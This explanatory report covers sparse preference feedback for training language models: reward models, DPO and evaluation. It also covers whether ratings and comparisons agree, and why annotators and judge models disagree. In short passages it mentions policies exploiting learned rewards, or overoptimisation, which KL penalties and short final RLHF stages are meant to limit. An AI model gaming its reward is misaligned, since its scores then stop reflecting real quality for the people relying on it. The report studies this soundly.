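# Curating sparse preference feedback, and its effects on reward models, policies and evaluation

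## What is sparse preference feedback, and how does it train a language model?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference tuning, somebody judges the model's answers, and training then makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

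Sparse feedback is a judgement that carries very little information per answer. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads an answer of several hundred words and records one score, or reads two answers and records which is better. Dense feedback carries more information, and takes the form of marks on individual sentences, written criticism or an edited answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) point out in *Peering Through Preferences* that dense feedback is also expensive to collect and to build into training. Most teams therefore use sparse feedback.

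Three papers developed the method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its output served as the program's reward. People judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times the size, trained only with supervised learning, 43% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions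 with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general instructions. Their labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the usual reason for having annotators judge answers instead of writing better ones: it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. However, the judgment is only relative, so the annotator marks one answer in a pair as the winner even if both are wrong.

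### The forms of feedback

An example prompt, from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject, is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Answer A gives the physical cause, which is that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions only light and the atmosphere "and stuff".

A rating is an absolute score for a single answer. A comparison is a choice between two answers to the same prompt; some papers call this a ranking. A graded comparison also records how much better the winner is. A tie is a judgement that two answers are equally good, which an annotator can state directly or imply by giving both the same rating. One-tap approval is feedback given with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in many chat products.

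| Form | A possible judgement of the two answers | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 7 | A gets 6, B gets 3 | 2.8 bits per answer |
| Comparison, no ties | A | 1 bit per pair |
| Comparison, ties allowed | A (or B, or "equal") | 1.6 bits per pair |
| Graded comparison, 8 points | A much better | 3 bits per pair |
| One-tap approval | Thumbs up for A | 1 bit per answer |
| Dense feedback | "B never names the mechanism", plus a rewritten B | No fixed limit |

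The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible responses, which is the most information, in bits, that a label can carry. Real labels carry less because annotators make mistakes and choose some responses more often than others. In the ratings of Bansal and colleagues, for example, about 80% of the answers scored above 4 out of 7.

A rating gives some idea of how good an answer is, but it is hard to decide what score a poem about roses in Shakespearean style deserves. Choosing between two such poems is easier, but the choice doesn't show how much better one is. Ratings and comparisons also often disagree about the same answers, as the next section discusses. Graded comparisons, which record how strongly one answer is preferred, seem like a compromise. Early work at Anthropic collected them on an 8-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties, but Lambert observes that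 the reward model was then trained only on which answer was preferred, without the strength of the preference.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, examined how much information is lost when feedback is reduced to a binary choice. It used HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia data set that combines preferences, scores and written comments. Binary choices supplied most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and scores and comments added a modest amount. This is slightly weaker evidence for binary feedback than it seems, because the target was itself a preference. The survey argues that a binary label or a score is not enough to find the step at which a chain of reasoning goes wrong.

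### Sampling and labelling

In the first step, sampling, a team picks prompts and a model writes two or more answers to each. Before an annotator sees the sky question, the team has decided that one-sentence science questions belong in the data, which model should answer them, and how many answers to draw. Bansal and colleagues used one model, Alpaca-7B, to write five answers to each of 5,200 instructions.

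Many teams want on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being tuned or from a recent version of it. Models phrase things differently, so labels on one model's answers may be a poor guide to another's. Lambert treats this as an important working assumption but concedes that the evidence for it is not well documented.

Annotators then label the answers under a feedback protocol, the rules that set the question, the scale, whether ties are allowed, and what the annotator sees. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields 6 comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Bansal and colleagues labelled their training data with GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge model, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. They showed it each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed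 the second time, and recorded a tie whenever it preferred a different answer. Such a tie may mean that the answers are equally good, or only that the judge model is sensitive to their order.

For the sky question, suppose the annotator picks A. The result is a preference pair: the prompt, A labelled chosen, and B labelled rejected.

### The reward model

A reward model gives any answer a numerical score. The usual construction takes a language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with one that outputs a single number. To learn from comparisons it needs some assumption that links scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the chance of preferring one answer to be the logistic function σ of the difference between two hidden scores:

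$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A at 2.5 and answer B at 1.5, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives about 88% and 3 gives about 95%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change it, so a score of 2.5 means nothing by itself, and teams set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the predictions either.

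Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. An unexpected label therefore changes the model more than an expected one, whether the label is informative or a misclick.

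One label also cannot determine how far apart the two scores should be. Training only on a single label that A beat B would push the scores apart without limit. If 100 annotators judge the pair and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. Few teams can afford 100 labels per pair, so in practice the reward model has to learn the size of these gaps from single labels on many similar pairs.

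The formula is convenient but only approximates how people choose. It implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows, but people make some mistakes on even the easiest pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random. The formula also doesn't account for ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference each way, while Bansal and colleagues dropped ties when training their comparison-based reward model. Ratings need a different loss, and a later section compares the alternatives.

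### Optimising the policy and checking the result

The policy is the language model being tuned, seen as a rule for producing answers. There are three common ways to tune it with preference data.

Best-of-n is the simplest method. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With A at 2.5 and B at 1.5, best-of-2 returns A. The policy doesn't change, which makes the method convenient for experiments on feedback (Bansal and colleagues used it for that reason), but the policy must write n answers for every one the user receives.

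Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process finds answers that score well for bad reasons, so the standard reward subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

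Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model; β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and tuning has made an answer 20 times as likely as before, the answer loses 0.3 points. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. Keeping them close is meant to prevent overoptimisation, which means raising the reward model's score so far that real quality levels off or falls.

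Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective above and solved it on paper. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Turned round, the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another, leaving a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its starting point:

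$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer, y_c, relative to the rejected one, y_r, and the step is larger when the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the policy gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it starts to write during training.

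The last step is evaluation. The tuned policy answers new prompts, and a person or judge model compares its answers with those of a reference model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's answer is judged better, with ties usually counted as half, so 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses give a win rate of 50%. Ouyang and colleagues reported win rates against their largest supervised model and also collected ratings from 1 to 7. The team therefore chooses a feedback protocol a second time, along with a reference model, and these choices can change the result.

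### What preference data are for in 2026

Much of the training once done with RLHF now uses automatic checks. A program that can test whether a sum is right or whether code runs can supply the reward, so nobody has to model human taste. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning uses only such checks. The reasons given are that every training prompt allows one and that a reward model would add noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes preference tuning as the stage that gives a model taste, but that teams often skip for reasoning and agent work with checkable results.

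Preferences are still used where no right answer exists, such as in judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a full eight-stage training recipe from Amazon that shows where they fit. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and several kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and a short final stage limits how long the model trains against it. This stage was also meant to address answers that had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful.

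That last stage used no new human labels. The team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference data set, ignored the recorded choices, and scored the policy's own answers with an openly available reward model. The policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the monitored mathematics and instruction-following scores moved by at most 1.3 points. The win rates come from a single judge model, whose preferences may differ from people's.

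Preference pairs are now used to compare actions as well as answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes a DPO stage for a model that does research with search tools. Each pair contains two continuations from the same decision point in a long task, such as one that calls a retrieval tool before answering and one that does not. This stage prepares the model for later reinforcement learning.

### What curation covers

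From here on, curation includes the choices of prompts, answers, annotators and question format made before labelling begins. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose original summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, to limit the influence of length on judgements of quality. Ouyang and colleagues hired annotators who did well on a screening test. Chang and colleagues found that the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following, and that prompts with complex constraints were no use at this stage because the reward model could not score them reliably.

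Preference labels contain two kinds of error. Label noise consists of errors that do not depend systematically on any feature of the answers, such as a tired annotator's misclick, and it averages out with enough labels. Systematic bias is a tendency to favour some feature, such as length or flattery. Collecting more labels from the same annotators will not remove this bias, because the reward model will only learn it more precisely.

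This second half of curation uses filtering, relabelling and weighting. Filtering drops pairs, such as those with an empty answer. Relabelling sends a doubtful pair back to the same annotator or to another one. Weighting sets how much each pair counts, and it can matter even when every label is right. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because the same answers appeared in different pairs. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training example and averaging the loss over them, so that a prompt with 36 comparisons counted no more than a prompt with 6.

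## Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree?

If one answer gets a 6 and another gets a 4, a direct comparison should favour the first. Teams rely on this assumption whenever they turn ratings into preference pairs, merge data sets that used different protocols, or train on comparisons and then evaluate with scores. Bansal and colleagues found that it failed for about 60% of pairs, but most of those failures were ties, and the study's design probably explains part of the rest.

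### The 2023 experiment

About 4,000 of the prompts came from Dolly, a public set of instructions written by people. Another 1,000 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks, and experts wrote the remaining 252. Alpaca-7B gave five answers to each prompt, each limited to 128 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated 24,600 answers from 1 to 7, seeing one at a time, and separately compared 46,500 pairs. The ratings cost $150 and the comparisons $600.

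For human labels, the team drew 500 of these pairs and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Four workers compared each pair, and four rated each of the 1,000 answers. All workers had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. Those comparing answers could also choose a tie, but were advised to do so sparingly.

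The team then converted each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-rated answer, or a tie if the ratings were equal. For the human data, they combined the labels of three randomly chosen workers by rounding the average rating to a whole number and taking a majority vote on the comparisons. They counted a pair as consistent only if the ratings and the comparison gave the same result, with a tie matching only another tie.

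The verdicts matched for 40.6% of the human pairs and for 42.0% of about 42,000 GPT-3.5-Turbo pairs, which leaves 59.4% and 58.0% inconsistent. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the wrong way round.) The human results were as follows, as percentages of the 500 pairs:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
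| Ratings: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

### What makes up the 60%

Two answers can both deserve a 6 while one is slightly better, so a clear choice between equally rated answers is hardly a contradiction. Adding up the cells of the published tables separates such cases from real reversals. Except for the first row, the figures below are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the paper.

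| | Human annotators | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie under one protocol, winner under the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Agreement where both verdicts were decisive | 66% | 62% |
| Cohen's kappa, all pairs | 0.11 | 0.06 |

In about three quarters of the cases where human ratings and comparisons disagree, one gives a tie and the other picks a winner. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share is 85%. Human ratings and comparisons picked opposite winners in only one in seven pairs. Both picked a winner in 41.5% of all human-annotated pairs, and they picked the same winner in 27.3%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, these figures were 23.2% and 14.3%.

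This is still poor agreement, since tossing a coin would give 50% on the decisive pairs. Cohen's kappa makes the same correction for the whole table. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if the two protocols had nothing to do with each other but kept their overall shares of ties and winners:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the human table, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371, or about 0.33, and kappa is (0.406 − 0.330)/(1 − 0.330), or 0.11. This version of kappa is harsh because it penalizes a tie against a choice as much as a reversal. On the decisive pairs alone, kappa rises to 0.32 for humans and 0.23 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is still low.

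If a team converted the human ratings into preference pairs, 59% of the pairs would have a winner. Direct comparison would confirm 46% of those winners, give a tie for 30% and reverse 24%. So the headline figure overstates how often the two protocols contradict each other, but converted ratings are a weak substitute for direct comparisons on data like these.

### Why the verdicts differ

Many of the pairs were probably too close in quality to judge reliably, because one small model wrote all five answers to each prompt and most of them scored well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the hidden scores of two answers differ by 0.2, an annotator picks the better one 55% of the time, and two independent annotators agree on just over half of such pairs. If the scores differ by 2, they agree on 79%. Annotators will therefore often disagree on close pairs even when they all apply the same standard.

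The data of Bansal and colleagues fit this explanation, though only weakly. When the human ratings favored one answer, its average lead was 1.58 points if the comparison agreed and 1.28 if it disagreed. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the leads were 1.22 and 1.12. Its ratings are whole numbers, so the smallest possible lead is 1, and an average of 1.22 means that more than three quarters of the leads were a single point. One worker's rating of an answer differed from the rounded average of three others' ratings by 1.08 points on average, so a one-point lead is about as large as an ordinary difference between people. The paper also reports that workers' votes were more one-sided on the consistent pairs. However, its description of the measure does not mention ignoring which answer the votes favored. Without that step, votes for answer 1 on some pairs would cancel votes for answer 2 on others.

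*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), a preprint about judge models, gives better evidence on close pairs. Six judge models compared pairs drawn from 200 school texts, seeing each pair in both orders. Teachers had already ranked the texts for readability, so the size of the gap in each pair was known. When the order was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. The experiment changed the order of the texts and not the protocol, but it shows how much of a judge's inconsistency can come from near-ties.

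It also suggests that frequent inconsistency need not ruin a ranking. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet once Brocai and Becker combined all the verdicts, the two models' rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). The harm to rankings came from mistakes on far pairs. Both of their data sets were educational texts, and inconsistency would harm the ranking more in a set with few far pairs.

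A coarse scale adds to the problem by giving unequal answers the same score. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave mostly 5s and 6s, and 57.4% of its rating pairs were ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of conflict between scores and comparisons on different scales, counting ties as Bansal and colleagues did. Moving from a 5-point scale to a 100-point one lowered GPT-4o's conflict rate from 27.95% to 24.01% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 23.32% to 17.94%, which left most of the conflict in place.

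A coarse scale also cannot explain the 17.5% of pairs in the human table where one answer was rated higher but the comparison was a tie. The scale was fine enough to separate these answers, but the people who compared them side by side still judged them equal or disagreed among themselves.

### Do people notice different things?

Bansal and colleagues favour the explanation that annotators attend to different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. For 50 of the prompts, they collected written reasons from three workers for each rating or comparison, and printed several examples.

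In one of them, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question around the word "peeling". The question had to mention PersonX and PersonY once each, contain 15 to 30 words, and have PersonX as its answer. Neither answer contained a blank. The first asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges, and the second told a long story in which PersonX peels an orange, PersonY asks for a sip of juice, and PersonX eventually gives in.

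Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the second. One thought it made more sense, and the other liked that it was a sort of riddle and found the first boring. The workers who rated the answers separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. They listed specific faults in the second answer: it was too long, repeated the names and had no blank. Seeing a single answer seems to have led workers to check it against the instructions, while seeing two led them to consider which was better to read.

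This doesn't support a general claim about which qualities people favour in ratings or comparisons. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. In discussing the peeling example, however, they say density helped the second answer in the comparison and hurt it in the ratings. None of the nine explanations printed with the example mentions density. Length doesn't appear to explain people's choices either, since the answers they preferred and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words.

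Another printed example is less dramatic and perhaps more typical. Both answers were decent. One received ratings of 6, 7 and 5, and the other 7, 6 and 7, giving rounded averages of 6 and 7. But the lower-rated answer won the comparison by two votes to one. One changed vote would have removed the contradiction.

The study includes a control that bears on this explanation. The team also collected ratings with both answers shown side by side and turned them into verdicts. These conflicted with the verdicts from one-at-a-time ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of ratings used the same 1–7 scale, so the difference between giving a score and making a choice cannot be the only cause of the disagreement. The team suggests that people judge by other qualities when they can see both answers.

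That may be right, but the team did not report two figures needed alongside the control. The first is how well side-by-side ratings matched the direct comparisons. A close match would have been good evidence that seeing the answers together matters more than whether they are rated or compared. The second is how often one-at-a-time ratings would conflict with a fresh set of one-at-a-time ratings. If that figure were, say, 50%, most of the 58% would be ordinary noise.

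### Different people, or the same annotator twice

In the human experiment, 13 workers gave ratings and a different 13 made comparisons, so the people changed along with the protocol. Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with different random sets of three workers and found a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, but every repeat drew on the same two groups, so the repeats cannot show what would happen if one group did both tasks.

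A rough check on their data suggests that much of the inconsistency between ratings and comparisons is the disagreement one would expect between any two groups of workers. To measure agreement between people on comparisons alone, they gave a full point for matching verdicts and half a point where only one verdict was a tie. On this scoring, agreement between one worker and the majority of three others was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63.1% for the human table (40.6 + 45.0/2, own calculation), so changing both the people and the protocol produced about as much agreement as changing the people alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second uses the combined labels of three workers on each side, which should be steadier than one worker's. The scoring is also generous, since chance would give about 56% on this table.

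The GPT-3.5-Turbo result seems to answer this objection only in part. The same model produced both the ratings and the comparisons, and they still disagreed on 58% of pairs. But the comparison prompt had no option for a tie, so every comparison tie (47.1% of pairs) is a case where the model's choice changed when the answers swapped places. The ratings had a winner in some of these pairs, which account for 19.4 of the 58 percentage points. That part of the disagreement measures sensitivity to answer order and has little to do with the change from ratings to comparisons.

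Other models were somewhat more consistent. A later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 54% of pairs and GPT-4 on 50%, based on a small sample with a stated margin of error of 4 points.

### When the same annotators rate and then compare

For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* data set, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two answers to a prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities. The same annotators then chose between the answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The scale had no middle option because the team wanted annotators to look harder at small differences, but annotators could declare both answers invalid. Three to five people labelled each pair.

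The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of strong preferences, and by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences.

A slight preference between two answers with the same rating counts as a disagreement under exact matching but barely lowers a correlation. This difference in statistics cannot be the main reason for the contrast, though. If ties count as 0 and the two possible winners as 1 and −1, Bansal and colleagues' table for human annotators gives a correlation of only about 0.20 (own calculation). Recording the strength of each preference would have raised that figure, but surely not to 0.90.

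The study's design is a better explanation for the agreement. The annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference had both answers in view while they rated them, so any effect of seeing the alternative was already in the ratings. They also chose between the answers just after scoring them, and few people will give one answer a 4 and the other a 2 and then prefer the second, so the agreement partly reflects annotators deliberately staying consistent with their own scores. The pairs may also have been easier to compare. Wang and colleagues mention that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which suggests a wider spread of quality than among five samples from Alpaca-7B. Finally, the figures exclude outlying labels and the 10% of tasks with the most disagreement.

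These differences all make agreement more likely, but they occur together in the two studies, so nobody can tell from the published numbers how much each contributes. The Nvidia result does show that ratings and comparisons can agree closely under some conditions.

Even there, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions than a 5-point scale. This is plausible, but their procedure could produce some of these preferences even when annotators saw no difference. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the average. If annotators who saw no difference picked "slightly better" for one side at random, the combined preference would favour one answer 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four, and always with five,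 because at least three of the five must pick the same side (own calculation). The 45.5% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of real distinctions that the ratings missed.

Conversely, in 7.4% of cases the combined preference was neutral although the ratings differed by a point or more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreeing annotators whose preferences averaged out.

### Newer judge models

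*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication with recent models. The team used 650 questions, each with an easy and a hard set of six answers. Six models of very different ability each wrote one answer in the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard set, much as Alpaca-7B had written all five in the 2023 study. Each judge model scored every answer twice, and the team checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. They separately measured how often a judge's choice changed when the two answers swapped places.

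| Judge model | Scores match comparisons, easy | Scores match comparisons, hard | Verdict fails order swap, easy | Verdict fails order swap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 33.2% | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.3% | 40.5% | 16.0% | 46.0% |

On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat had the best match of all thirteen judges, at 41.5%, which is almost exactly the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the prompts and scoring differ. Feng and colleagues also do not say how a tie counts in the match, which matters most when answers are close. Still, the problem remained for answers from a single source after two years of improvement in models. The same judges did far better on the easy set, which supports the close-pair explanation.

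Gemini-2.5-Pro's choices were the most consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, but they agreed with its own scores less often than GPT-5-Chat's did. A judge model that passes a test for order effects may therefore still give scores that conflict with its choices, so a team that plans to use both scores and choices needs to test for order effects and for agreement between the two.

The *TrustJudge* experiments also show how much the choice of answers matters. Wang and colleagues took answers from many models and balanced them so that every rating level was equally common. On these answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and comparisons conflicted in 24.35% of pairs, less than half the 58% in the 2023 study, even though the scale had five points instead of seven. GPT-4o's rate was slightly higher, at 27.95%. The highest rate was 58.75%, for a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training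 on reasoning, which was about double the ordinary version's rate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge.

Some of the conflict comes from instability in the scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models rated the same answer ten times, and at least 20% of the ratings differed from the judge's most common score. In the same paper, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated answers on a 1–5 scale and gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. Because the ratings and preferences came from different models, this result mixes a change of annotator with a change of protocol, as the human half of the 2023 study did.

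Some evidence also suggests that a judge's criteria shift with the answers it is judging. Feng and colleagues had judge models write out their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. The judges' verdicts then changed 16.1% less often when the order of the answers was swapped, so shifting criteria explain some of the instability but probably not most of it.

Twenty graduate students also compared answers to 50 of the questions, and each pair was shown in its two orders to different students. Their verdicts differed for 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Both verdicts came from the same comparison protocol, so close pairs would show this much disagreement even without ratings.

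## Who should give the labels, and what should be done when annotators disagree?

People following the same protocol often choose different answers. In the 2023 study, workers agreed 62.7% of the time. Later papers measured agreement on other tasks. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared documents from their own occupation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care dialogues. In *MKA* (2026), experts marked professional work as passing or failing explicit criteria.

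| Source | Agreement between people | AI label's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 62.7%, one worker against a majority | 60.5%, against the same majority |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0%, between two people | 72.0%, against the majority |
| *GDPval* | 71%, between experts | 66%, against experts |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 (kappa for several raters) | 81.3%, against the majority |
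| *MKA* | 99.8%, between experts | 96.2%, against experts |

Differences in what raters were asked probably explain much of this range. Raters have no checklist for judging persuasiveness, but the criteria in *MKA* cover things like computed values and required fields, and all three raters gave the same verdict on 99.7% of them.

Published agreement figures also depend on whether the labels were filtered first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890. This was calculated after removing outlying labels and the pairs with the most disagreement, as was also done for HelpSteer2-Preference. On unfiltered labels, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia set of ratings, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of about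 10,000 comparisons with four labels each.

### Why agreement sets a ceiling

Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each annotator finds it with probability r, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

If two annotators each independently choose the correct label with probability r, they agree on a fraction r² + (1 − r)² of pairs, which is 58% when r is 0.7. By the same formula, the 71% agreement in *GDPval* implies an r of about 0.82 (own calculation, ignoring ties). *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, applies the same reasoning to three possible verdicts and estimates an r of 0.839 from 71.7% agreement.

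A perfect reward model tested against single labels would score only r, the share of labels that are correct. If r is 70%, a model that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs scores 66%, so the test shrinks a real difference of ten points between the two models to four. *TripScore* corrects for this, which raises its model's agreement from a measured 60.3% to an estimated 68.9%.

The ceiling applies to measured accuracy. Random labelling errors partly cancel over many training pairs, so a reward model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its data, but a test built from the same kind of labels won't show that it has.

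All this assumes that one answer really is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead treats each label as a random draw from a population's preferences. If seven people in ten prefer A to B, no model can predict a randomly chosen person's choice on that pair more than 70% of the time, and the three who prefer B haven't made a mistake.

### Why people disagree

Some labels are careless. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Attention checks catch people who don't read the answers, but may miss those who read them too quickly.

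Conscientious annotators also change their minds. Ten participants in the same study returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The sample is very small, but the result fits the previous section's evidence on close pairs.

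Vague instructions leave annotators to choose their own standard. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The company that manages the annotators may also affect how strongly they state their preferences. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those hired through Translated more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators to be decisive, but the two groups also judged different prompts.

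Lack of expertise is another cause of disagreement. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. In MultiPref, two of the four labels on each pair come from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers (*ResponseRank*, 2025), so the dataset would allow a direct test of whether expertise helps.

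*Diverging Preferences* is the main attempt to classify the causes of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues took pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators preferred different answers, and left out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of cause from 100 examples per data set, and three of the authors then labelled 50 new examples from each. A pair could have several causes.

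| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
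| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

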